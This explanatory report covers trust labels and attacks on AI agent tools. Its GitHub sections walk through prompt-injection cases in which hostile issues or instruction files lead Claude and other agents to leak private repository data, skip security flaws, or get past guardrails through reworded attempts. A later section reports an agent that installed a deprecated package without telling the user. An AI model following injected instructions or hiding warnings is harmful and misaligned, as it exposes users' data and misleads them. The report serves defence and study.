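To dispute a name on ClawHub, a claimant files a public form with evidence such as a project's GitHub history, proof of domain ownership, or control of the same name on npm. ClawHub's staff can then transfer the name, hide the plugin or refuse the request. Unlike the MCP Registry's automatic proofs, staff can consider who owns a trademark or whether a name is misleading, so a lookalike name that passes every technical test could still lose a dispute. But somebody has to notice the problem and complain, and until then users see the false label. The MCP Registry requires proof before an entry appears, which better protects against a stranger using someone else's exact name.

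ClawHub does more than the MCP Registry to examine the software itself. After reports of malicious skills in February 2026, it added two scanners, VirusTotal and ClawScan, which can block a skill from being downloaded. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills on ClawHub that the scanners had not blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts behind them after Unit 42 reported the skills.

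Scanning would not have exposed any of the 23 plugins whose code was harmless, because it was the publisher's name that was false. The five malicious skills would have passed a name check if their authors had published them under names of their own.

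## How AI models respond to official-sounding claims

A person who sees `@openclaw/` in a plugin's name can look up who owns the account. A model choosing a tool usually receives only the server's name and the tool's name, description and inputs. None of these fields shows whether anyone has verified the publisher, but the tool's author can write "official" or "trusted" in the description. If models treat such words as evidence, they will favour tools whose authors are most willing to use them.

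### Adding a sentence to a description

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, used 258 requests from a public benchmark to test how AI models respond to official-sounding claims. Each request came with one suitable tool, to which they added a second that did the same job and took the same inputs but had an edited description. They ran every request with the tools in both orders because position strongly affects which tool a model uses. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

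The table gives the share of cases in which each model correctly used the edited tool and the share in which it correctly used the original. A model could call both, so the two figures can add up to more than 100%.

| Added to the description | GPT-4.1: edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| "Developed by Google." | 66.7% / 46.5% | 37.4% / 37.6% |
| "Trusted by OpenAI." | 55.2% / 42.2% | 39.0% / 36.8% |
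| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide." | 57.9% / 45.0% | 38.2% / 37.8% |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| A claim to be the most effective tool, with a request to use it whenever possible | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| Several of these edits combined | 75.6% / 6.2% | 69.6% / 6.2% |

Company names had a moderate effect on GPT-4.1 and almost none on Qwen2.5-7B, while the claim about maintenance affected both. In a wider comparison of ten models, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini responded especially strongly to its maker's name, using the tool labeled "Trusted by OpenAI" in 76.0% of cases and the original in 8.8%. All ten models are now old, and most were small even by the standards of the time, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would do.

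Either tool would have done the job, so the models didn't exactly choose badly. A person comparing two identical products might also take the one described as maintained. But the developer of a harmful tool can add that claim as easily as Google can. Nobody checked it, and it stays in the description if the developer abandons the tool.

The effect also appears with real skills and somewhat newer models. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) took 100 skills from ClawHub and made copies that differed only by one added sentence. They had an agent choose between the original and a copy, in 2,000 trials for each of four models, including GPT-5. The agent picked the copy in 77.6% of trials on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Claims about security or maintenance had less effect than exaggerated claims about abilities or direct urging to use the skill, but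 they still made the agent more likely to pick the copy.

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested claims of authority separately from other kinds of praise. In the main experiment, adding a phrase such as "Vouched for by well-known software architects" made GPT-5.4-mini pick a tool 24 percentage points more often. For the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, the increase was 7 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Superlatives such as "world-class" produced increases of 39 and 31 points respectively. In a separate exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not respond to claims of authority on their own, though it did favour full sales copy over a neutral description. Official-sounding language seems to work like other praise, and less effectively than superlatives. This conclusion is tentative because no single kind of praise had a significant effect on the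 three types of task Wang held back for a final check, although that check could only have detected fairly large effects.

Praise also had less influence when the request made clear which tools were unsuitable. Neither GPT-5.4 model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, even when its description praised it highly. Praise raised the share of picks going to tools that asked for unnecessary data access by at most 3 percentage points, but the requests in that test stated outright that no personal data was needed. The models had more trouble with numerical limits. With all four kinds of praise combined, the share of GPT-5.4-nano's picks going to a tool whose limit was too small for the task rose from 16% to 51%.

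A name seems to affect a model's choice of tool less than a sentence does. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five models in August and September 2026, changing one field at a time. Changing server names had weaker effects than changing the inputs, and in some cases models preferred the less common name. Renaming an email tool's `to` field to `recipient_id` cut its share of picks to between 1% and 10% against an otherwise identical tool. But the study compared common server names with less common ones, not a famous company's name with an unknown company's, so it doesn't rule out an effect from a well-known brand.

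### False claims about a competitor

A publisher can also get an agent to choose its software by making a false claim about someone else's. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) asked agents to choose between two software packages that did the same job. One publisher falsely claimed in its description that work on the other package had stopped or that its own package was the maintained successor. The publisher gave the agent no instructions and changed only its own entry, so a filter for prompt injections would find nothing.

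In the main test, the agent chose the dishonest publisher's package in all 72 cases. In one case, the honest package had 69 times as many weekly downloads and a release fourteen months newer. The agent noticed the dates but still accepted the dishonest publisher's claim. The researchers measured whether the agent called the installation tool with the wrong package, but they blocked the installation itself.

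They then attached a valid signature to the dishonest publisher's package. The agent still chose the package in 69 of 72 cases, and in half of its replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the publisher's claim that a competitor had stopped work. The signature showed only who had published the package and that it had not been altered, but the agent treated it as evidence that the publisher was telling the truth.

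Across thirteen other agents, the false claim succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, but individual rates ranged from zero to nearly every case. A developer therefore can't tell from the average whether a particular agent is safe or easily misled.

Telling the model who made the claim did not help. Louck and colleagues rewrote each description as a statement by its publisher, and the agent still chose wrongly in all 72 cases. It repeated the attribution and then treated the statement as true. The strongest version of this warning reduced the attack's success rate to 4.2%, but it disrupted more honest choices than deleting the suspect sentence did.

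Louck and colleagues recommend a check outside the model. A catalogue already records who published each package, so software can look for descriptions in which one publisher makes claims about another's package, without checking whether the claims are true. When the researchers used this check to decide which entries to act on, it stopped 130 of 131 otherwise successful attacks and affected none of 348 honest choices. The check allows publishers to describe their own packages, so a publisher's false claim that its own package is "actively maintained" would pass.

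### Labels that the client has verified

A client can check who published a tool instead of relying on the tool's description. For instance, it can look up the tool's registered name in the official MCP Registry and offer the model only tools from publishers the user has approved. A tool's author cannot bypass this rule by writing a better description, though the limits of verified names still apply.

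The client could instead show the model a "verified" label and let it decide. The label would then reach the model as text, alongside tool descriptions where an author could imitate it. None of the experiments described here compared the same tool with and without a publisher badge that the client had checked. Studies of other verified and unverified labels offer some discouraging evidence about what might happen.

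In one experiment in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), a model received a claim that was true in one version of a task and false in another. When the claim came with authenticated delegation, meaning proof that the sender had been given authority, Claude acted on the false version 33 to 42 percentage points more often. Its rate of acting on the true version rose by a similar amount. Authentication made the model rely on the claim more but didn't help it tell whether the claim was true. The experiment combined proof of identity with a grant of authority, so it can't show the effect of identity alone. In a later experiment, signed claims did not consistently make models more likely to act.

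Models can also pay too little attention to where information comes from. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, changed only whether a statement came from a trusted source. This changed the models' actions in only 5.4% of cases, even in the group of tasks where it made more difference. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports a similar pattern for search results labelled as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, adopted the results less often when they carried a label, but which label they carried made almost no difference. It adopted 68.5% of results labelled Reuters and 69.5% of those labelled Reddit, although it was instructed to consider the labels.

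In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), a claim of authority made no difference to whether agents sent unauthorised requests. They sent them in all 60 cases without the claim, so adding it could not have increased the rate.

False identities have a clear effect when an agent delegates work to other agents. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave a coordinating agent four assistants, one of which had a harmful goal. They changed the model family displayed for an assistant without changing the model that ran it. When they swapped the labels, so that models from the coordinator's own family appeared to be outsiders and outsiders appeared to belong to its family, the coordinator obtained the harmful response nearly three times as often. Of three defences, hiding the identities helped most consistently. The labels were on agents, not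 tools, but the result suggests that a client may do better to remove an unverified identity than to pass it on.

Giving the model a way to check a claim looks more promising. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a reliable tool for checking which code belonged to an item. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time, including in the 96 where it had been given a false code. The study had no matched group without the tool, and looking up a code is much simpler than judging software. *ProbeID* (2026) proposes verifying an MCP tool's identity from its behaviour, which could expose a substitute.

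### The FakeGit campaign

In these experiments, researchers gave the models the candidates to choose from, but an agent searching the web may find tools that criminals have planted. *AgentBaiting* (July 2026), a report from Island, which sells a secure browser to businesses, described about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories in a campaign called FakeGit. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers. The AI-themed part of the campaign peaked in April, when its operators created nearly 300 repositories. Another security company, Straiker, had flagged fake MCP servers carrying the same malware earlier in the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories*.

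The operators copied real projects and wrote convincing installation instructions that led to malware that steals passwords and active login sessions. One fake used the name of a skill collection with more than 67,000 stars and received 63 stars. Another came from an account whose name was one character different from an established developer's. The official MCP Registry's login check does not catch this kind of lookalike.

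Island also found more than 600 listings for the campaign's repositories on public AI registries, including LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market. It could not tell whether the operators had submitted the repositories or the registries had collected them automatically. Some registries reproduced the attackers' installation instructions, including the download link, so a user who checked a registry for a second opinion would have found the same text under a more reputable name. Island advises people not to treat a registry listing as evidence of legitimacy. That advice is reasonable for registries that copy entries without checking them, but too broad for those that review code.

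The campaign's files were downloaded more than 14 million times from about 200 repositories. That total covers the whole operation, including repositories unrelated to AI, and a download is not necessarily an infection, so it doesn't measure how many people installed a fake skill or MCP server.

Island tested whether AI assistants would find the repositories without being given a link. It asked Claude Code for a free skill for writing cinematic prompts and for instructions to install it. Claude Code found a harmless repository and a malicious one. It recommended the harmless one but presented the malicious one as a usable alternative, and repeated that repository's instructions to download a program and click past any security warning. In other runs, Claude Code inspected the malicious repository more closely, recognised its contents as suspicious and refused to recommend it.

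Gemini and ChatGPT did worse when asked for a link to a free MCP server for the retailer Walmart. Gemini's first recommendation was a malicious repository, which it described as free and open source. ChatGPT listed the same repository among three options and called it the best place to start.

These tests show that the failure can happen, but not how often. Island does not report the model versions, the number of runs or how often Claude Code refused. It published only two requests, both for free tools in areas where the campaign had planted a repository, and neither asked the assistant to check whether a tool was safe. Ordinary users ask for many things that no attacker has prepared for, and the assistants may have changed since July. The tests also cannot be used to rank the three products because the requests differed.

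In the published examples, the assistants gave advice but installed nothing, so the user could still stop. But a user may treat an assistant's recommendation as another trust label, assuming the assistant has looked at the code. When Claude Code refused, it had examined the files. According to Island, a genuine skill or MCP server consists of source code and a manifest, a file describing the package, while the campaign's downloads contained a disguised Windows program. Island recommends rejecting any skill or server that installs through a downloaded executable. This rule may exclude some honest tools, but an assistant or a user can apply it without knowing who the publisher is.

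## GitHub's official server: a genuine tool that reads hostile text

A user who installs GitHub's own MCP server avoids fakes like those in the FakeGit campaign. But the genuine server also passes on text that strangers have posted on GitHub, which can contain a prompt injection. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), a report by the Zurich security company Invariant Labs, showed how an outsider could use such text to expose a user's private data.

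The researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private ones holding personal information about the account's supposed owner. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, through GitHub's server. Then, posing as an outsider, they posted an issue (a bug report or suggestion) in the public repository, which anyone can do under GitHub's standard rules. The issue looked like a proposal to give the project's author more recognition, but it also asked for details from the author's other repositories.

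Next, they acted as the user and asked Claude 4 Opus, a new model at the time, to look at the open issues. Claude reached the hostile issue and followed its instructions. It read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request in the public one, disclosing the names of private repositories, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

Invariant Labs ran the attack on repositories it had prepared and reported one successful run, but no success rate. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked.

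### Instruction, permission and action

The outsider supplied the instruction but had no access to the private repositories and never connected to the server. The permission came from the user's credential, which covered both public and private repositories. The model turned the issue's text into tool calls, and the server ran them with that credential.

Each step was legitimate on its own. GitHub lets strangers post issues, the server is meant to return them, and owners may copy their private text into a public repository. The server receives each call without the conversation behind it, so it could not distinguish calls prompted by the user from calls prompted by the issue. Invariant Labs therefore called the problem architectural and argued that GitHub could not solve it alone by patching the server. heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reported that the demonstration used no bug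 in the server.

The *Official Technical Assessment* written for Defra, the UK's environment department, observes that an agent adds a third party to the relationship between user and server. It concludes that the server's security depends entirely on the strength of its credentials. But in this attack, what the credential could access mattered more than its strength. Nobody stole or guessed it, and the attack worked because the credential gave access to every repository the user had.

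The "official" label was correct. GitHub had published the server, and checking its namespace or signature would have confirmed this. A third-party server with the same tools and credential would have been just as exposed. The user needed to know who had written the issue, which the server's label didn't show.

### The three conditions for data theft

This one server was enough for data theft because the demonstration met all three conditions of the test mentioned earlier, from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

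| Condition | In the demonstration | One way to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | The credential covered private repositories | Use a token limited to the public repository |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Anyone could post an issue | Hide text written by outsiders |
| A way to send data out | The agent could open a public pull request | Use read-only mode, if the agent has no other way out |

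Removing any one of these conditions stops the attack. An agent that cannot read private repositories has nothing to leak, even if it follows the instructions in the issue. The third condition is the hardest to remove because almost anything that contacts the internet can carry data, including a request for an image or a link that the user clicks. Read-only mode stops GitHub's server from opening pull requests, but it does not restrict a web tool from another server.

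Willison had worried that users would assemble the three capabilities by combining several servers. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, his post about the demonstration, he noted with some surprise that GitHub's server supplied all three by itself. When researchers find such a hole in a finished product, the vendor usually blocks the route by which data gets out. No vendor can do that for users who choose their own tools, because none controls the whole combination.

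He is also suspicious of products that claim to detect 95% of prompt injections. An attacker can keep rewording an issue with little effort. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, twenty attempts would give a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but a detection rate measured on single attempts makes such a filter look safer than it is.

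The three conditions describe data theft, but a prompt injection can do other kinds of harm without all three. *mcp-security-workshop* (2026), a catalogue of documented attacks, includes one in which text from a web application led an agent to transfer ownership of the application to the attacker. The attack needed hostile text and a powerful tool, but it didn't need to send out any private data.

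### Approving each call

By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm individual tool calls. In DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers said developers could avoid the attack by checking and approving what the agent did. The user had asked only about issues in a public repository, so a call to read a private one should have looked odd. Claude Desktop would have asked again just before the agent created the pull request containing the salary.

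Invariant Labs suspected that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. It gave no figures, but Anthropic's later data on how often people bypass prompts in Claude Code support the suspicion, and approval fatigue makes users less careful with the prompts they still see. "Always Allow" is also too broad for this server, because if a client exempts tools by name, a user who exempts file reading for a public repository also exempts it for every private one. Prompting only for calls that write to a public place would interrupt users less often and would still have shown them this leak before it happened.

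Invariant Labs also recommended that once an agent has used one repository, software should block its calls to any other for the rest of the session, so that the protection does not depend on anyone's attention. The company sells a product that enforces such rules, but a token limited to one repository gives similar protection. Both methods prevent tasks that need two repositories, such as copying a fix from one project to another, and neither protects private material in the repository where the agent is working.

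### What GitHub has added since

In August 2025, GitHub began scanning the inputs of tool calls that its hosted server makes to public repositories. If it finds a secret, such as a password or access token, it blocks the call, though most users can override the block. GitHub acknowledged that this would not stop leaks of other data. The scan would probably have allowed the demonstration's pull request, because a salary and a plan to move abroad are not secrets in this sense.

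In December 2025, GitHub added another safeguard. By default, the server now removes hidden text from issues and pull requests before the model sees them, including invisible characters and instructions that a web page would not display. This helps when an issue looks harmless to a person but contains hidden instructions for the model. The filter would not remove the text of the issue in the demonstration, which was written in ordinary, visible English.

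The same release introduced lockdown mode, which users have to turn on. In public repositories, it withholds text written by anyone without push access (the right to change the repository's code). This is still a check of origin, but it checks who wrote the text, so it could have stopped the attack. GitHub's announcement listed the tools that read single issues, pull requests and their comments, but not the tool that fetches a repository's list of issues, where the demonstration began. GitHub's documentation for automated workflows describes the coverage more broadly.

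The obvious drawback of lockdown mode is that an agent using it cannot read bug reports from strangers, which open-source projects rely on. Soon after the demonstration, DevClass called a proposed filter of this kind interesting but crude because it would hide many useful contributions. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) found a further restriction in August. The tester, who was not a collaborator on the repository, could not read even an issue by someone who presumably had push access, because the server lacked permission to look up the author's rights and returned an error.

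This is inconvenient, but it is the right way for a safeguard to fail. By contrast, when the official MCP Registry could not check a container image, it accepted the entry. Lockdown mode has also had faults that could let outsiders' text through. Aikido reported incorrect authorisation checks, which version 1.0.3 fixed. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644*, versions before 1.1.2 could check one user's request with another user's credentials when several people shared a server.

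### GitLost and other cases in 2026

GitHub launched Agentic Workflows in February 2026. A workflow lets an agent running on Claude or GitHub Copilot respond automatically to events in a repository. In July, Levi's *GitLost*, a report from the security company Noma Security, described an attack much like the one from 2025. Levi's team posted an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a sales executive. After an automated process assigned the issue, the agent read a file from one of the same organisation's private repositories and posted its contents in a public comment.

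GitHub had built guardrails against this, but the researchers got past them by trying different wordings. The agent ran automatically, so no user was there to approve the calls. The data leaked through the same comment that made the agent useful. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi explains the result with Willison's three conditions.

Accounts differ on who was at fault. The Next Web's *GitLost* reported Noma's view that no code change could fix the flaw, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) called the workflow misconfigured. Both views are defensible. The attack would have failed if the workflow had not had read access to the organisation's other repositories. But an organisation might have a good reason to grant that access, such as letting the agent answer questions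 that involve several projects, and could easily assume that GitHub's guardrails made it safe.

Two earlier cases led to stolen credentials. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) describes how a hostile issue could make Copilot leak an access token. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has since patched the flaw. In April, Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reported similar leaks from agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. GitHub at first called the leak from its own agent a "previously identified architectural limitation", then reopened the report and paid the researcher $500.

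Researchers staged all of these attacks, but criminals may be trying the method too. Microsoft (2026) observed prompt injection attempts in public repositories whose automated workflows used agents from several vendors. It advises treating such a workflow as high-risk if it reads untrusted text and can also access secrets, use file-reading tools or communicate externally.

### How newer models fare

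In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran attacks in real GitHub workflows that automatically reviewed pull requests or handled issues. They put hostile instructions either in the text of an issue or pull request, as in the cases above, or in an instruction file, which coding agents look for in a repository and treat as guidance from its owner. An outsider can include such a file in a pull request, and the workflow may copy it into place before the agent starts.

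The table shows how many of the attacks succeeded against seven of the nine models. The other two, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the same results as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

| Model | Through issue or pull request text | Through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
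| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The stronger models resisted hostile text in issues and pull requests, which is an improvement on what Claude 4 Opus did in 2025. Most of them still obeyed the instruction file. The file's name works as a trust label because the agent treats anything with that name as the owner's instructions, although nobody has checked who wrote it. One such file contained an instruction not to report a certain kind of security flaw, and Claude then approved code with that flaw, which it had flagged when the file was absent. This attack did not require private data or a way to send data out.

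The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack only five times, and five failures in a row are statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 43.4%. They also tested a fixed set of attacks, while Levi's team kept changing its wording until the attack worked. Results also vary with the surrounding software. An attack on Claude Code that used pull request text to steal a token failed every time on GitHub and GitLab but succeeded in all five runs on Hugging Face, another site for sharing code and models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all since released newer models that these tests do not cover.

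Isbarov and colleagues also tested refusing automated review to anyone outside a trusted list. This blocked all nine attacks in that test, and the workflow still completed four of five legitimate tasks. But the filter checks only who submits a pull request, so it doesn't stop a hostile instruction file already accepted into the project.

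## Anthropic's reference servers: flaws before and after maintenance ended

The attacks on GitHub's server did not depend on a bug in it, but Anthropic's own reference servers did have bugs. Anthropic created these servers to show other developers how to build with the protocol. The maintainers still look after some, but they archived others in May 2025 and stopped fixing them. Both groups carry the correct publisher's name, so you can't tell which ones are still maintained by checking who published them.

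Model Context Protocol lists seven current reference servers, including Git and Filesystem, and introduces them as a way to give models "secure, controlled access" to tools and data. But its *Security Policy* for the same repository describes the servers as educational examples that are not ready for production use, and excludes them from vulnerability reporting. A user who has read only the list could reasonably expect the servers to be more secure than the policy indicates.

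### Three flaws in the Git server

Git is a program that records successive versions of a project's files in a folder called a repository. Anthropic's Git server lets an AI model read, search and change the repositories on a user's machine. Yarden Porat, a researcher at the security company Cyata, noticed a mistake in the server's code while reading it to learn how the official servers worked.

Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* explains that users could start the server with a setting meant to restrict it to one repository. The server never checked the location in an incoming call against this setting, so it would open any repository on the machine. The tool for creating repositories didn't check locations either. An attacker could use it to turn a folder of login keys into a repository, then have the server's other tools read the keys into the model's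 context.

The third flaw was in the tool that compares versions of a file. It passed its input straight to Git, which treats some inputs as options instead of version names. One option writes the result to a file. The result was usually empty, so the call erased that file's contents.

An attacker could do any of this without access to the machine, by placing a prompt injection in a README file, an issue or a web page that the assistant would read. The Hacker News (2026) gives each flaw two severity scores out of ten, one on the older version of the standard scale and one on the newer.

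| What the server failed to check | What an attacker could do | Severity, older / newer scale | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it created a repository | Turn any folder into a repository | 8.8 / 6.5 | 2025.9.25 |
| Inputs it passed to Git | Overwrite any file | 8.1 / 6.4 | 2025.12.18 |
| Whether a call stayed within the permitted repository | Reach any repository on the machine | 7.1 / 6.3 | 2025.12.18 |

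All three flaws count as high on the older scale and medium on the newer one, so a company that requires action only on "high" flaws might or might not have acted, depending on which scale it used.

The most serious outcome, running an attacker's program, required a second tool. Git can run commands listed in a repository's own settings. The Git server had no general way to write those settings, but the Filesystem server did. With both connected, an attacker could use prompt injection to add a command through the Filesystem server and trigger it through the Git server. Many AI code editors could also write files themselves, and Cyata judged that most set-ups at the time had either such an editor or the Filesystem server.

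Cyata therefore overstates slightly when it says the flaws work in any configuration. An attacker can read and wipe files in any configuration, but can run code only in some. Reading a file into the model's context doesn't send it to anyone, though an agent with a mail or web tool could then send it.

### Nearly six months to a fix

Cyata first reported the missing location checks and the file reading on June 24, 2025. The report came back a day later marked "informative", meaning Anthropic had not accepted it. Cyata kept looking for ways the flaws could cause more direct damage, and on July 6 it sent a second report about overwriting files and running code. Anthropic reopened the case later that month and accepted it on September 10. The maintainers committed the last fixes on December 17, nearly six months after the first report.

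They removed the tool for creating repositories. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes two checks on the inputs passed to Git. The server now rejects anything that looks like an option and confirms that the rest names a real version. Sources differ slightly on which copies are safe. INCIBE gives version 2025.12.17, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* gives a release date of December 8. Cyata is the most cautious of the three, advising version 2025.12.18 or later.

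Several of the checks that people are tempted to skip when a tool has a good label were relevant to these flaws. Porat found the first flaw by reading the code, so a code review would have been worthwhile even though Anthropic was the publisher. An approval prompt that showed each call's inputs could have revealed a strange file location, but a user who had exempted the server from approval would not have seen the prompt.

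A client that relies on annotations might have skipped the prompt too. An honest author would mark a tool that compares two versions of a file as read-only. But the bug meant this tool could destroy files, so the annotation would have been false without anyone lying.

Careful users who had restricted the server to one repository were let down most, because the server was supposed to enforce that limit itself and did not. A sandbox that gave the server access to a single folder would have kept it away from files elsewhere despite the bug. The same applies to other servers, including those with a read-only mode. A limit inside the server can fail if the server's code has a bug, but the operating system or the service behind the server can impose a limit that doesn't depend on that code.

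The fix did not reach every copy of the server, such as those pinned to an earlier version. Shahar Tal, Cyata's chief executive, called the server "the one developers are expected to copy", and any developer who had copied the faulty code into another server would have to correct it there too. Tal also took the flaws as a sign that MCP servers in general need closer scrutiny. One server is weak evidence for that, and Cyata sells security products for AI agents, but it is fair to conclude that Anthropic's developers can make ordinary programming mistakes even when working with a protocol they wrote.

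### Archived servers that agents still install

Users of the Git server could move to a new version, but the archived servers have no newer version. The archive's front page, which Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search* reproduces, describes them as historical and warns in capitals that they come with no security guarantees. The warning is hard to miss for a developer who visits the page, but a coding agent can install a package without going there.

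In November 2026, Glow Labs, the research group of the security company Glow, published a study of how this happens. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes one session from the study. A developer wanted a GitHub server set up, and the agent chose Anthropic's archived server over the one GitHub maintains.

Glow reviewed transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, one whose publisher advises against further use. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have supplied the package's name from its training data. In the other 2%, the user asked for the old package by name.

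Glow looked only at sessions where a deprecated server had already turned up, so the 98% is the share of those choices that came from the model's memory, not the chance that an agent will pick a deprecated server. The share could be 98% whether agents chose a deprecated server in 100 of 10,000 sessions or in 5,000 of them. The figure suggests that telling users to stop requesting old packages would achieve little, since they seldom request them.

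A transcript also cannot prove where a model got a name, but training data is the most likely source, because Glow saw the same pattern with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in several clients. Many tutorials and example configurations from the protocol's first months presumably use the old names, and models from all three companies could have learned them there.

The name the agents remembered was genuine. The archived packages' names begin with `@modelcontextprotocol/`, the project's own namespace on npm, so a client that allowed only packages from that namespace would have accepted them. These packages came from the right publisher, which had stopped maintaining them, whereas on ClawHub unrelated accounts had used the official scopes.

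### Four unpatched flaws

Glow found four high-severity vulnerabilities in the archived servers. The worst is in the server for Puppeteer, a tool for controlling a web browser. A prompt injection can make the server start any program on the machine in place of the browser. The client allows this because the developer has already approved web browsing. Even reading the approval prompt carefully doesn't protect the developer, because the prompt is only about browsing the web, not running other programs.

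The maintainers closed Glow's report as out of scope, saying that nobody maintains the server any more, so no fix will come from that repository. Help Net Security reports no known attacks using these flaws.

The deprecated packages that Glow counted had more than 17.3 million npm downloads after July 2025, all of them after the maintainers had archived the servers. Five of the packages were among the hundred most popular MCP packages on npm. Downloads do not equal users, because automated systems and repeated installations add to the count. The total covers all the deprecated packages in Glow's count, including those without the four flaws.

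The download counts could still mislead someone who uses popularity as a sign of quality. Every installation by an agent adds to a package's count, whether or not a person chose it, so a package can keep looking popular because models learned about it in training and agents keep installing it.

Standard security software is also likely to miss these servers. Developers usually start them with npx, which downloads and runs an npm package in one step, so the package never appears in the project's dependency list, where a scanner would look. Software that monitors the machine detects a trusted program installing a public package, which is routine. The four flaws also have no CVE numbers, so a scanner that compares installed versions with public vulnerability lists can't recognise a vulnerable Puppeteer server. It can recognise an old copy of the Git server, whose flaws do have CVE numbers.

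### Who could stop the installations

Having the agent look a package up before installing it may not be enough, because the agent may never pass on a warning that the user could act on. In one session that Glow reviewed, the agent checked the package on npm, received a message that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and never told the user. One session doesn't show how often this happens.

Nadav Claude Cohen, a vulnerability researcher at Glow, named four groups that could do something about the problem.

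| Who | What they could do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI clients | Refuse deprecated servers or warn the user, including about servers already installed | It protects only users of the clients that do it |
| Makers of AI models | Update what models know about package names | Retraining is expensive, and Cohen thinks it unlikely |
| Owners of the packages | Fix the flaws | The maintainers have said no fix will come from the archive |
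| Security companies | Check an agent's commands just before they run | It needs a client that supports such checks and a user who has installed them |

Cohen thinks only a fix by the owners would protect people who keep using these servers. He points out that the security companies' option already works without waiting for the other three groups, though Glow, a security company, would benefit from it. The clients seem the best place for a lasting solution, because a client can use ordinary software to check a package's status on npm and stop the installation until the user decides, however the model responds to the notice. New training would help only temporarily, because a model's knowledge would start to go out of date again as soon as the training ended.

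The owners can't easily withdraw the packages. According to Cohen, npm lets owners withdraw a package only if no other public package depends on it, just one person owns it, and its downloads over the previous week stayed below 300. The archived GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in one week and has six owners. npm itself removes packages that contain malware, but Cohen found no case where it had removed one for a vulnerability.

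The maintainers said they would consider marking the Puppeteer package as deprecated on npm, which would show a warning at installation. But a deprecated package still installs through npx, and an agent may be the only one to see the warning. The owners could go further and publish a final version that only directs users to a replacement. This would break set-ups that people rely on, which may be why maintainers hesitate to do it, but those set-ups use software with known flaws.

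Companies can act without waiting for any of these groups. Help Net Security suggests searching configuration files for the deprecated packages, switching to the service owner's server where one exists, approving a single server for each service, and adding npm's deprecation status to the approval criteria. A list of approved publishers will not catch these packages, so companies have to list individual servers instead and recheck the list from time to time.

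### The dispute over the official software kits

The protocol's maintainers also publish official software kits that developers use to build their own clients and servers, and many other companies' products contain this code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers a survey of 542,207 software components by the security company OX Security. In April 2026, before that survey, OX Security claimed that the kits contained a "systemic vulnerability".

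The complaint concerns how a client starts a server on its own machine. The client gives the kit a command, and the kit has the operating system run it. The kit then exchanges messages with the new program through standard input and output, an arrangement called stdio. The kit does not check beforehand that the command starts an MCP server. If it starts something else, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run.

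OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* argues that every product built on the kits inherits this danger. Its researchers made more than 30 reports to affected projects and ran commands on six live services. They report over 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. The download figure is a poor measure of danger, because a program that always starts the same server with the same command gives an attacker nothing to change.

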